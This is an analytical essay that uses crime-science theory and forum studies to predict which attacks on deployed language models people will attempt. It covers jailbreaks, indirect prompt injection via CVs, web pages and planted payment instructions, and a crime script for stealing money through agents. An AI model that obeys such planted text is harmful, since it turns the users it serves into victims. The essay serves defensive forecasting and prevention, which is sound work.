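# Predicting which attacks on deployed language models will be attempted

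## Attacks that are possible and attacks that are tried

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Companies build these models into chatbots, search tools, coding assistants and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Security researchers have found far more ways to make these products misbehave than people outside laboratories seem to have tried. This gap matters to defenders because working on attacks that nobody attempts takes time away from stopping the ones people will attempt. Crime science, a field that developed from the study of burglary, car theft and vandalism, explains offences by what offenders want, what opportunities they meet and what they do instead when something blocks them. It may also explain this gap and predict which attacks people will try.

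### What a deployed language model consists of

A deployed language model is a model in real use inside a product, together with the data, tools and accounts that the product connects to it. For example, a product might help a recruiter sort job applications. Its developer writes a system prompt, a block of text that sets out the model's job and rules and comes before whatever the recruiter types. The applications are retrieved data, which the product fetches and adds to the model's input when needed. If the product can also send invitations or update a calendar, it has tools, which are functions that run when the model's output calls for them. These tools need credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and permissions for the recruiter's mailbox and calendar. An agent uses tools in a loop. The model's output picks a tool, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model produces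 its next output, sometimes with no person checking in between.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses in language model products to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Websites have had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers learned to prevent this with queries that keep the form's contents separate from the commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have such a fix, because they have no inherent way to distinguish instructions from data. He advises designers to limit what the product can do once somebody has fooled it. If he is right, many attacks will remain possible for as long as models work this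 way, and a list of possible attacks will do little to help a defender predict which ones to expect.

### Four kinds of attack

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the product's own user, who writes a prompt meant to make the model produce what its rules forbid. For example, a user who wants instructions that a chatbot refuses to give might ask it to play a character who has no rules.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document so that a model reading it will follow them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. The attacker doesn't need to use the product, and the person harmed is often the one using it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview.

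Stealing accounts or computing access doesn't require a clever prompt, because the thief wants the model to work as its makers intended. For example, someone might find a company's access key in public code and use it to run their own work at the company's expense.

The remaining kind is the use of a model to commit a crime against others, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write and translate the messages for a romance scam. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes a scheme by Hayward and Maas that separates crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI, in which an AI system acts as an intermediary in unlawful activity. The romance scam is a crime with AI, while an injection that exploits a flaw in a product is a crime against AI. Real crimes can fall into more than one category. The fraudster may steal an account, jailbreak the model behind it and then write to the victims. Different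 defenders could stop different steps, which is a reason to count the steps separately.

An attempt here means an attack made by someone who is not testing on the defender's behalf, whether or not it succeeds. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This counts as an attempt even if no agent paid. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, a large and respectable company, had been sending AI agents prompts meant to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse, and that the company said it would stop.

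### Five questions about any attack

The statement that prompt injection is a serious threat could mean that the attack can work, that it works well, that people will try it, that their attempts will succeed, or that it will do a lot of harm. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as though it settled another, but one can be true while another is false. Suppose one attack works in nine out of ten laboratory trials but nobody ever uses it, while another works once in a thousand tries and a spammer sends it a million times. The less reliable attack would produce about a thousand successes outside the laboratory, compared with none for the other.

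The second question and the fourth are easy to confuse. Feasibility is the chance that an attack works if a competent attacker tries it. The success rate among real attempts depends on who attacks, how skilled they are and which products they target, so it may be well above or well below the laboratory figure.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, offer a way to sort the evidence. They ask how likely people are to apply a given AI system to a given malicious use, and they divide the inquiry into plausibility (can the system do it even once?), performance (how well does it do it?) and observed use (do people do it in practice?). They had the misuse of models in mind, the last of the four kinds of attack above, but the stages fit a technique used against a product just as well. Set against the five questions, they line up like this:

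| Question | Stage | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attack work? | Plausibility | Red-teaming, by people or by other models |
| How well does it work? | Performance | Benchmarks, experiments, comparison with other means to the same end |
| Will anyone try it? | Observed use | Monitoring by the provider, investigations, incident databases |
| Will the tries succeed? | Observed use, with performance as a rough guide | The same records, if they include failures |
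| How much harm follows? | Observed use | Study of known cases |

Red-teaming means having people think and act like an adversary. The work of Greshake and colleagues belongs to the plausibility stage. They showed that planted text could steer Bing's chat product and code-completion tools, and listed threats ranging from data theft and fraud to prompts that spread themselves by email. They thought every known cybersecurity threat could conceivably be mapped onto such products. A single success shows that an attack can work, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have succeeded. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

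Performance tests come closer to measuring what an attacker considers when choosing a method. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters written by people and by a language model to 7,132 US state legislators, who answered the machine-written letters only slightly less often. The most useful tests for a forecaster compare a method with its alternatives, because a person who can get the same result more easily another way has little reason to use the new method, however well it scores. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result drew wide attention, but the study did not check whether a search engine would have served them equally well. Later studies that made the comparison had less clear results. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai et al.,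 2026) tested how much useful help models give with fraud and cybercrime over several turns of conversation, and found that safeguards made a significant difference. "Uncensored" models gave more information, and in more usable form. The study did not measure how many fraudsters seek that help.

Only observed use is direct evidence of whether anyone tries an attack, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. People who attack products hide what they do. A provider can monitor the traffic on its own service, but nobody can do the same for a model that anyone can download and run. A single output often looks innocent until an investigator learns where it went. The cases that come to light may also differ systematically from those that do not, and Goldstein and Sastry note, citing research on cyberattacks, that collecting more public cases can make this bias worse. Mai and colleagues note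 that incident reports rarely specify which model an offender used or how the existing defences performed. Today's record may also be a poor guide to next year's products, since people who ignored one generation of a tool may take up the next.

Falling back on the earlier stages for that reason would be a mistake. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US government analysts in the 1980s feared that public source code for encryption would let the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. The analysts were wrong about who would use the technology and for what, and no amount of testing the code would have corrected that. Such errors often come from mirroring, the assumption that an adversary will do what the analyst would do in the same position. A security researcher who ranks attacks by ingenuity may be making the same error.

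### Why crime science suits the problem

Crime science studies crime events in order to reduce them. The name dates from the founding of the Jill Dando Institute at University College London in 2001. According to Pease in *Crime Science*, the field is distinguished by its focus on the crime rather than the criminal. Much of criminology studies how offenders come to be the way they are, or how courts and prisons work. Wortley, Sidebottom and colleagues, in *What is crime science?*, trace the alternative to the 1970s, when governments had few ideas left because of doubts about whether treating offenders did any good. In an early study of boys who ran away from residential schools for juvenile offenders, Ronald Clarke found that features of the school predicted absconding better than anything about the boys. Such results led to situational crime prevention, which changes the immediate setting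 so that an offence takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward.

This approach is practical for forecasters because it relies on information they can get. Nobody can interview the people who will attack a product next year, and few of those who attacked one last year ever reached a court, but the product's owner knows who can reach it, what it holds and who watches the logs. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar case for cybercrime in general, arguing that people with no criminal profile will offend when the setting makes it tempting. The approach also applies to acts that aren't crimes. Coaxing forbidden text out of a chatbot may violate only the terms of service, but the person doing it still has an aim and a choice of means.

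A theory that takes the supply of offenders as given can predict how attempts will be distributed over products and methods, but it is little help in predicting their total number, and it may miss a small group with unusual aims. In a 2012 review of the field, Clarke thought such concerns were exaggerated and pointed to work that applied situational methods to organised crime and suicide bombing. But it is easier to prevent such an act by changing its setting than to predict that someone will plan it, and the predictions below are about typical attempts.

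### Four predictions

The predictions draw on rational choice theory, which models offenders as people weighing effort, risk and reward, and routine activity theory, which concerns when an offender will meet a suitable, unguarded target.

The motive prediction is that most attempts will serve ordinary aims, such as making money, promoting something, getting forbidden content or blocking scrapers (programs that copy websites in bulk), and that few will aim at the worst possible harm. The payment text and Alibaba Cloud's prompts both fit, but two cases are too few to show what share of attempts have ordinary aims. A broad sample in which a large share of attempts aimed at mass injury, or at destruction for its own sake, would count against the prediction. The sample would have to come from somewhere such attempts could show up, and a careful terrorist's attempts may well not appear on public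 web pages.

The reuse prediction is that most attempts will reuse a few low-effort techniques that already work, and that new research attacks will spread slowly. It would be much less plausible if methods from research papers made up much of the real traffic within weeks of publication, or if attackers used many techniques about equally often. David C points out that an injection can be reworded endlessly, so rewordings of an old technique shouldn't be counted as new ones. A scan that searches for familiar phrases will also find familiar techniques, regardless of what else attackers are using.

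The opportunity prediction is that attempts will rise where applications are easy to reach, hold something attackers can gain from, and are poorly watched. Felson and Clarke (1998) observed in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* that thefts of a new product peak while it is growing and reaching the mass market, then fall off once nearly everyone can afford one. Attacks on language-model products may rise in the same way without falling off later, because the target is often the mailbox or bank account behind the product, which doesn't lose its value as the product spreads. Evidence against the prediction would be attempts unrelated to these three conditions, such as a public agent with access to payments drawing no more of them than an internal tool with nothing worth taking. Raw incident counts could mislead here, because the fewest attacks will be reported on products that nobody watches.

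The displacement prediction is that closing one route will move some attempts to the nearest easy substitute and end others. Clarke describes the older dispute behind it. If opportunity only determines when and where an offence happens, blocking it should move the offence and leave the total unchanged, but if opportunity is one of the causes, some offences should stop. The prediction fails if attempts across all the plausible substitutes add up to the old total after a route closes, if no attempts move, or if they move to harder methods while easy ones remain open. Felson and Clarke reported that evaluations had usually found little displacement and had never found it to be complete. Those evaluations mostly dealt with physical settings, where a thief who is blocked has to travel or learn a new kind of crime. Someone whose prompt fails on one chatbot can paste it into another within a minute,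 so of the four predictions, this is the one whose older evidence is least safe to apply to language models.

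## What attackers want and how they choose

Situational crime prevention rests on an account of how offenders make decisions. Cornish and Clarke call it the rational choice perspective in *The Reasoning Criminal* (2017, first published in the 1980s). They assume that offenders expect to benefit from their crimes, that they make choices, however rudimentary, to get that benefit, and that these choices make some sense given how little time, ability and information they have. The benefit is often money, but Smith notes in *Rational Choice* that it can also be emotional and need not make sense to other people.

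None of this requires much calculation. Two contributors to the book found that many robberies were impulsive. Cornish and Clarke accept that offenders don't think as they would under expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot will probably start with a prompt that worked for a friend, and give up after a few failures. A method from a research paper might work far more often, but this person would have to know about the paper and understand it. This is one reason to expect attackers to reuse old techniques.

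### Taking up crime and committing a crime

Cornish and Clarke distinguish involvement decisions, which are about whether to start, continue or give up a kind of crime, from event decisions, which are about committing a particular offence. In their example of burglary in a middle-class suburb, a person's upbringing, friends and needs may make them ready to burgle over the years, and an urgent need for cash may then lead them to decide to do it. The burglar chooses a house much more quickly, based mostly on visible signs of the effort, likely takings and immediate risk.

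Many people who attack language-model products will have decided to offend (the involvement decision) long before those products existed. A spammer who starts planting text for shopping assistants to read has only made a new decision about which offense to commit (an event decision). So a new tool or target can change what existing offenders do without creating many new ones, and evidence about one of these effects is weak evidence about the other.

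Cornish and Clarke also insist on studying narrow types of crime, because burglars in public housing and burglars in rich enclaves tend to be different people with different methods. "Jailbreaking" is probably too broad a category for the same reason. A teenager who wants a lewd story and a fraudster who wants a thousand phishing emails may paste in the same prompt, but they will tolerate different numbers of failures, and only the fraudster is likely to pay for a better prompt.

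Some people offend without having planned to. Wortley argued that a setting can supply the motive as well as the opportunity, for instance by frustrating people or making an offence look excusable. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, replied that this happens only in limited circumstances, but they sorted offenders into three ideal types to account for those cases. Predators come ready to offend and look for a chance. Mundane offenders are mostly law-abiding people who commit ambiguous offences, such as fiddling expenses, and want an excuse. Provoked offenders react to pressure or irritation. A job applicant who hides a line in a CV to sway screening software looks like a mundane offender, and a website owner who plants text to counter scrapers looks like a provoked one. A plain warning on the application form might stop the applicant, but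 a professional thief would ignore it.

### Crime scripts

An event decision is a series of smaller decisions. In 1994, Cornish's *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* set these out as scripts, an idea borrowed from cognitive science, where researchers had used scripts to describe everyday knowledge. The standard example is a restaurant visit, in which a customer enters, waits for a table, orders, eats, pays and leaves. A crime script likewise divides an offence into scenes, from preparation and entry through the main action to the aftermath and exit, and lists the people, equipment and places that each scene needs. Cornish drew up scripts for subway mugging and car theft. Because the thief works in a hostile setting, each scene can fail, and a defender could intervene wherever failure is possible.

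Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, applied the method to business email compromise, a fraud in which somebody impersonates a manager and asks an employee for an urgent payment. Its script has seven steps. The first four are research on the target, which used to take so much time that fraudsters mostly went after larger businesses. AI can automate that research, which makes small organisations worth targeting. The treasurer of one small sports club received such a request and became suspicious because the tone was slightly wrong. Cisco Talos considers the best point to intervene to be when the message is delivered, since email providers can spot unusual accounts and bursts of outgoing mail whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

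A similar script can be written for an attack on an agent that can make payments. In this example, the attacker uses indirect prompt injection to steal money.

| Scene | What the attacker decides | What the attack requires | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Whether to try agents at all or stay with a familiar fraud | Agents in real use that can pay, and an account that does not lead back to the attacker | Identity checks on new accounts |
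| Entry | Where to place the text | Agents that read material from strangers | Limits on what the agent may read |
| Waiting | Whether to wait for agents or draw them in | The arrival of an agent with access to funds | Payment tools that work only when the user has asked to buy something |
| Main action | How much to ask for | A model that follows the text, and a payment that nobody checks | Spending caps, lists of approved payees, confirmation by a person |
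| Aftermath | How fast to move the money | A payment that settles before the owner notices | Delays, alerts and reversals |
| Cashing out | How to turn the proceeds into spendable money | A way to convert them at an acceptable cost | Tracing and frozen accounts |
| Exit | Whether to repeat, change or stop | Text that stays in place unnoticed | Removal of the page |

A laboratory test of prompt injection usually covers only part of the attack. Suppose the planted text works on nine in ten of the agents that read it, one visiting agent in a hundred can make payments, and one in ten of those will pay a stranger without asking anyone. The attacker then receives a payment from about one visit in 1,100, and must still keep the money and convert it into a usable form. A forecaster could learn very little about how attractive the crime is from the laboratory result of nine in ten, even though that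 result is correct.

Scripts also depend on the motive. Cornish points out that stopping someone who steals a car for a joyride takes different measures from stopping someone who steals one for export. A seller might plant text so that a shopping agent recommends a certain brand of kettle. Unlike someone who plants text to steal money, this seller needs no anonymous account or way to launder money, because the proceeds arrive as ordinary sales, and the agent doesn't need access to funds. Because it requires so much less, planted text meant to promote something should be more common than planted text meant to steal, unless theft pays enough more to make up for the difference.

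### Six motives and the attacks they lead to

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, call the opportunities, costs and benefits of a particular kind of crime its "choice-structuring properties". Attackers with different aims will care about different properties, so knowing an attacker's aim should narrow down which attack they will choose.

People who want money compare an attack with every other way they know to get it. They will probably prefer to steal accounts and computing access, which they can resell, and to use models to speed up frauds they already commit. They will probably attack agents that hold funds or valuable data once such agents are common and the money is easy to collect. They have little reason to make a chatbot say something offensive, or to extract dangerous knowledge they have no buyer for.

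People who want forbidden content are after the output itself. They will probably try jailbreaks, switch to a more permissive model or pay someone who already has a way to produce the content. Indirect prompt injection is of little use to them, because the output would usually appear on somebody else's screen. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, quote a 2023 forum advertisement for AI-made fake nude pictures of real people at $1 each, or $75 for ninety. The buyers never attack a model themselves, so a count of jailbreak attempts would miss them. The price also doesn't indicate how much harm a picture does to the person in it.

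Promoters want a model to mention, rank or recommend something. They will probably target search tools, shopping assistants and software that sorts applications, and avoid anything that breaks the product or alarms its user, since they need the user to trust the answer. They may not need an injection. Hughes and colleagues found forum members comparing ways to get chatbots to mention their brands, such as building up a presence on Reddit and other sites that chatbots draw on. One member claimed to own more than 30 per cent of the sources a chatbot used for one niche topic, but said this had not yet brought any traffic. Injection will therefore probably appeal most to promoters who can't get the same result by posting large amounts of praise online.

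Site owners who want to protect their content will probably put instructions on their own pages, telling visiting agents to stop or giving them useless tasks. They have no reason to seek out products that never visit, and an identifiable business has good reason not to steal from its visitors. A defensive motive doesn't guarantee restraint, though. Alibaba Cloud's prompts were written to get more from visiting agents than anyone needs to turn a scraper away.

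Attackers who want status or amusement need an audience, even if it is only a few friends. They will probably produce jailbreaks and absurd chatbot answers that fit in a screenshot, and seldom attempt a theft that nobody will hear about. Those who want status are also the most likely to defy the prediction that attackers will reuse known methods, because other hackers respect a new trick more than an old one, whereas a fraudster gains nothing from originality itself.

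States can pay for attacks that bring in no revenue. They will probably target particular organisations, work patiently and value secrecy, so they are unlikely to plant large numbers of crude injections on public web pages unless they want cover or disruption. Hughes and colleagues expect truly new techniques to come mainly from places with large research budgets, including state security services, and note that the well-known cases of AI-assisted hacking almost always have state links.

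These motives can overlap, and the list isn't complete. Some people who order fake nude pictures want to humiliate the person shown. Hughes and colleagues consider AI-assisted harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

### What forum members did with AI

Hughes and colleagues looked for evidence of how offenders had taken up AI. They used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre maintains. A keyword search found 97,895 threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to December 2025. A statistical model grouped these by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them by hand. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions. A later extension to 10 July 2026 brought the total to 175,290 threads and added 575 to the hand-read sample.

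Of the threads the researchers read by hand, 600 came from random samples, half spread across forums and dates and half across topics. The other 2,603 came from a language model asked to find discussions of AI-assisted coding. About 80 per cent of its choices were relevant, although it nearly always put them in the wrong subcategory. The researchers found that the model's selection alone would have given a misleading picture, because the random samples contained other uses that were far more common. The study is therefore good evidence about which uses exist and how members talk about them, but percentages calculated from the hand-read sample would be unreliable.

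Members mostly used language models and image generators for get-rich-quick schemes, small frauds and passive income. They filled blogs with generated text to earn advertising money, wrote e-books for sale, and produced messages and pictures for romance scams. Many of these schemes already relied on automation because each page or victim brought in little money. When Google's AI summaries and the move to chatbots cut traffic to their sites, members used AI to produce more pages to make up for the lower returns. They still had to do a lot of editing and posting by hand to avoid detection.

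Members who could already code gained the most from coding help. They used chatbots in place of web searches and cheat sheets, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Novices benefited little because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong and could get ready-made scripts from other members. The researchers found no credible account of a member using a language model to discover a new vulnerability. In 2026 many members began using Claude for coding, as programmers elsewhere did, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and people who finished a project often couldn't make money from it.

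Freelance programmers among the members reported falling prices, and romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead. Some scammers went back to slower, more personal conversations at higher prices because customers had become wary of automated ones.

The most relevant finding for attacks on deployed models is that the researchers saw no discussion of practical ways to exploit companies' use of language models, apart from some talk of badly built websites that programmers had made with AI. Members discussed attacks on corporate chatbots only as news stories. But late in 2025, one member hesitated to deploy an attack without knowing whether bots would process its payloads or "just scrape it and move on." The attack may have been feasible, but the member had too little information to tell and no easy way to find out.

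Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had brought large gains, members would have sold tools, guides and services based on it, as they have with earlier techniques. This inference is reasonable for anything that keeps its value when sold, but weaker for an injection that stops working once enough people know about it, since its owner would do better to keep it secret.

### AI in the stages of fraud

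In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the anonymous Tor network, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud and searched for 32 AI-related expressions, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake". They found 1,102 matches, or 0.30 per cent of all posts and comments.

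| Stage | What members discuss | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and infrastructure | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks and their defences | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
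| Extraction | Laundering and cashing out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The first AI mention in Execution came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in Extraction came after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has entered the early, knowledge-building stages of fraud and has hardly touched the later, operational ones. The figures more firmly support a narrower conclusion, that mentions of AI are concentrated among people who talk about hacking. The hacking community accounts for 62 per cent of all mentions. In the other eight communities together, the rate is about 0.14 per cent. At that rate, Execution would have had about nine mentions and Extraction about fifteen. They had three and five, which is fewer, but these counts are small. Identity, which the researchers place among the later stages, has about the same rate as Technique.

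Mentions also don't measure use. A launderer who asks a chatbot to polish a letter to a bank has no reason to mention it, and a hacker may often discuss ChatGPT without using it to commit a crime. But the search did cover attacks on models. The category that included prompt injection, jailbreak prompts and terms such as prompt engineering had only 77 matches in 373,024 posts and comments, so fraudsters on Dread evidently spent little time discussing how to attack language-model products.

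### Who is missing from the forums

Both studies cover only people who discuss crime where researchers can read it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see invite-only groups or larger criminal organisations, and that members may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube. People who have found something profitable have a reason to keep quiet about it, and people are generally poor judges of how much a tool has improved their own work. The Dread data end in January 2026 and the Cambridge data in July 2026, so neither can show what offenders have done with models released since.

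The lack of discussion of prompt injection on crime forums is fair evidence about small-time fraudsters but weak evidence about nearly everyone else on the list of motives. Someone adjusting a CV, a shop that wants better rankings and a publisher annoyed by scrapers would probably not think of themselves as criminals, and neither they nor state hackers need a crime forum.

### When a motive model can be wrong

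If we can assume that an offender had any purpose at all, and information as poor as the facts require, then every act will look rational once it has happened. Cornish and Clarke warned of a version of this problem in their own field. When researchers interview burglars about past crimes, the two sides may together produce "a largely fictional gloss of rationality." The reviewer of the book for Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books, a review site at Rutgers University, praises a more modest approach, in which researchers start by assuming rational choice and then study departures from it. But researchers can identify a departure only after they say what a rational offender would have done, and a forecaster has to say this in advance.

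In 2022 a forecaster might have reasoned that easy access to coding help would bring novices into technical crime. The Cambridge findings show that this had not happened on the forums up to mid-2026, and Hughes and colleagues offer two explanations. Novices already had ready-made scripts, so coding was not what held them back. They also valued the company and identity that came with learning from other hackers. A careful crime script could have supplied the first explanation beforehand, because it would have shown which step of the crime was hard. The second explanation adds a new benefit after the result is known, and the same wish to belong could also have explained novices flocking to AI hacking groups.

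A model of an attacker's motive can be tested when the forecaster identifies the motive from something other than the attack it is supposed to explain, sets out the attacker's other options and what each would require, and states what would count against the model. For planted payment instructions, the evidence could be where the money would go. If attackers want money, most of the instructions should name accounts from which someone can collect. If most do not, pranks or tests are a better explanation. If planted praise is meant to sell products, it should favour those whose sellers control the page or have paid its owner. Text meant to protect content should appear on the content owner's site, and finding most of it on other people's sites would count against that motive.

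Sundriyal and colleagues expect that if generative AI ever finds substantial operational use in this fraud ecosystem, it will appear first in Extraction, where posts draw the most discussion. They give no date, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong for now.

Prices allow a stricter test of whether customers treat one source of fake nude pictures as a substitute for another. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of these pictures could measure how well safeguards on image generators work, though they did not track it themselves. In early 2026, the image generator of Grok, the chatbot built into X, let ordinary users make sexualised pictures of real people. Suppose the customers of paid services knew about Grok. If they wanted only the pictures, those services should have lost business or cut their prices within weeks. If neither happened, the customers were paying for something else,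 such as privacy or better quality, and a forecast that treated the two products as substitutes would have been wrong.

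## When an attack pays

Money is the easiest attacker motive to model because most of the gains and costs are measured in the same unit. Someone who lives off crime needs an attack to bring in more than it costs over months of trying. Many attacks that work wouldn't be profitable over that period, which may explain a good part of the gap between the attacks researchers demonstrate and the ones people try.

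### The profit condition

Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that internet users can't all have an attacker of their own who tries every attack he knows until one works. Security engineers have traditionally assumed such an attacker, which means a defender is safe only if she blocks every attack. When Herley was writing, about two billion people used the internet, so even two million attackers, a third as many as the world had software developers, would have faced a thousand users each. Most of those users ignored most security advice and came to no regular harm.

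Herley's attacker has to make a profit on average. Suppose this attacker tries an attack on n targets. Building the attack costs F, and each try costs another c. A fraction p of the tries end in money, and each of those brings in g. The total profit is npg − F − nc, and dividing by n gives the profit per target:

pg − (c + F/n)

Here pg is the expected gain, E[G], and the bracket is the average cost, C. The attack is worth making only if

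E[G] − C > 0

The gain from an attack is an average over every attempt, so failures lower it. The cost covers the whole job, including finding victims worth attacking and turning access into money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This sometimes works and would look clever in a demonstration, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

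Herley argues that online crime has costs, though people often speak as if it were free. If attacks were free, attackers would hit every target continuously, and spam would crowd out all other traffic. A script may find a few dozen victims in a day at almost no cost, but nothing guarantees that it will find as many on later days.

Outsiders most often forget the cost of cashing out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, who accept a reversible transfer from the victim's account and send the money on irreversibly. Thieves can use a mule only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. Recruiting mules is harder to scale than stealing passwords, so the supply of mules limits the whole business. Herley thinks this is why stolen bank credentials sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Infected computers sold for even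 less, at roughly $100 to $180 per thousand. Those prices are well over a decade old, but the reason for them, that access still has to be turned into money, hasn't changed.

The condition covers only attackers who want money, and Herley leaves those with other motives out of his model.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

In the profit per target, F/n shrinks as the attacker adds targets, while c stays where it is. An attack with a tiny c can therefore pay even if it hardly ever succeeds. Herley calls an attack scalable if its total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people it reaches. If C(N) is the total cost of attacking N users, then

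C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

Phishing emails and worms are scalable. The cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of targets, as when a thief reads passwords over people's shoulders or researches each victim before writing to them. Some crimes are scalable only at first. The Nigerian letter scam starts as a mass mailing, but a person then has to work on each victim who answers.

Scalable attacks reach nearly everyone, so Herley advises everyone to defend against them. But they make up a minority of attack types, and a message sent to millions of people alerts defenders and attracts competitors. Non-scalable attacks draw less attention, but each victim has to yield enough to justify the effort. Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that such an attacker needs value to be both visible and concentrated among a few people. By its count,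 fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker seeking wealth would ignore nearly everyone.

An instruction planted on a public web page scales well because the same text can attack every agent that reads it. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which agents trade based on a news feed. A false news item costs less than a cent to generate, however many agents read it. In the experiments, one item led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000. The attacker profits by buying before the agents do, but the estimated profit is only about $10 per agent, so earning $5,000 would take 500 agents on the same feed. A defender who judged the attack by the $16,000 of forced orders might well overestimate the attacker's profit by a factor of a thousand or more.

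To write an injection for one company's internal assistant, an attacker has to learn what the assistant reads, what it can do and who checks it. Most of that work is useless against another company.

### Finding the targets worth attacking

A non-scalable attack can still pay if the attacker chooses targets well. Herley treats this choice as a classification problem, like a medical test. A target is viable if the attack would succeed and bring in more than it costs. The density d is the share of the population that is viable, and T is the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even.

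The attacker looks at whatever is visible, such as a job title or an address, and attacks the targets that look promising. This picks out a fraction tp of the viable targets (the true positive rate) and, by mistake, a fraction fp of the others (the false positive rate). In a population of N, the attacks hit d·tp·N viable targets and about fp·N others. If d and T are both small, the viable ones make up a large enough share only when

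tp/fp ≥ T/d

In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is viable (d = 0.0001) and the attacker needs one success in 20 (T = 0.05). T/d is therefore 500, so the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest. For comparison, mammograms achieve a ratio of about 14.5, after decades of work and millions of examples.

An attacker can raise the share of attacks that succeed by choosing targets more selectively, but then misses most of the viable ones. On an illustrative curve from Herley, if one target in 100,000 is viable, an attacker who needs one attack in ten to succeed can profitably attack fewer than 1 per cent of the viable targets. The rest stay safe because attackers can't tell them apart from everyone else. A beginner faces the further problem of needing a large collection of past victims to learn what victims look like.

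The density of viable targets affects an attack's profit more than intuition suggests. Suppose that when one target in 100 is viable, nine in ten of the targets a signal flags are viable. When only one in 100,000 is viable, Herley puts that share at 0.09 per cent. His approximation doesn't hold for a signal this accurate, and the full version of Bayes' theorem gives about 0.9 per cent, but the attacker loses money at either rate.

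The same calculation applies to attackers looking for agents to rob. As long as few agents can spend money, researching companies one by one to find them will probably cost more than it returns, unless the companies advertise an assistant that pays invoices. Herley suggests that defenders make profitable targets harder to identify by creating phantom bank accounts that waste attackers' effort. Decoy agents that appear to hold funds could do the same.

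### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Profit also affects how often attackers change their methods. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, a flaw in software. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) propose that people who attack the general public won't build or adopt a new exploit while the old one still brings in enough money. Standard risk models assume instead that somebody will eventually exploit every vulnerability.

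In their model, an attacker pays a large fixed cost for each exploit and almost nothing to keep it running. Of N machines, a fraction θ have the vulnerability, and owners patch them at a rate λ, so that Nθe^(−λt) machines remain open after time t. A new exploit costs C, earns r per machine and opens up a further fraction Δθ of the machines. If the attacker discounts future income at rate δ, the time to wait before introducing the new exploit is

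T* = (1/δ) · log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · Δθ · N]

provided the expression in square brackets is at least 1. The wait gets longer as the new exploit becomes more expensive. It gets shorter as each machine earns more or as the exploit reaches more new machines. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches no new machines, so Δθ is zero and there is little reason to build it. If C falls to zero, the constraint disappears and the all-powerful attacker of the standard models returns.

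Allodi and colleagues draw three main predictions from this. Mass attackers will mostly use one exploit per software version, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones.

They tested these predictions on records from 2013 or earlier, which the security company Symantec had gathered from more than a million computers, each followed for up to three years. Each row describes a pair of attacks and lists the vulnerability behind each attack, the delay between them and the number of machines that received the pair. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's subtitle are these rows, of which there are 2,324,500. The data contained 1,573 different signatures, which are patterns that security software uses to recognise attacks.

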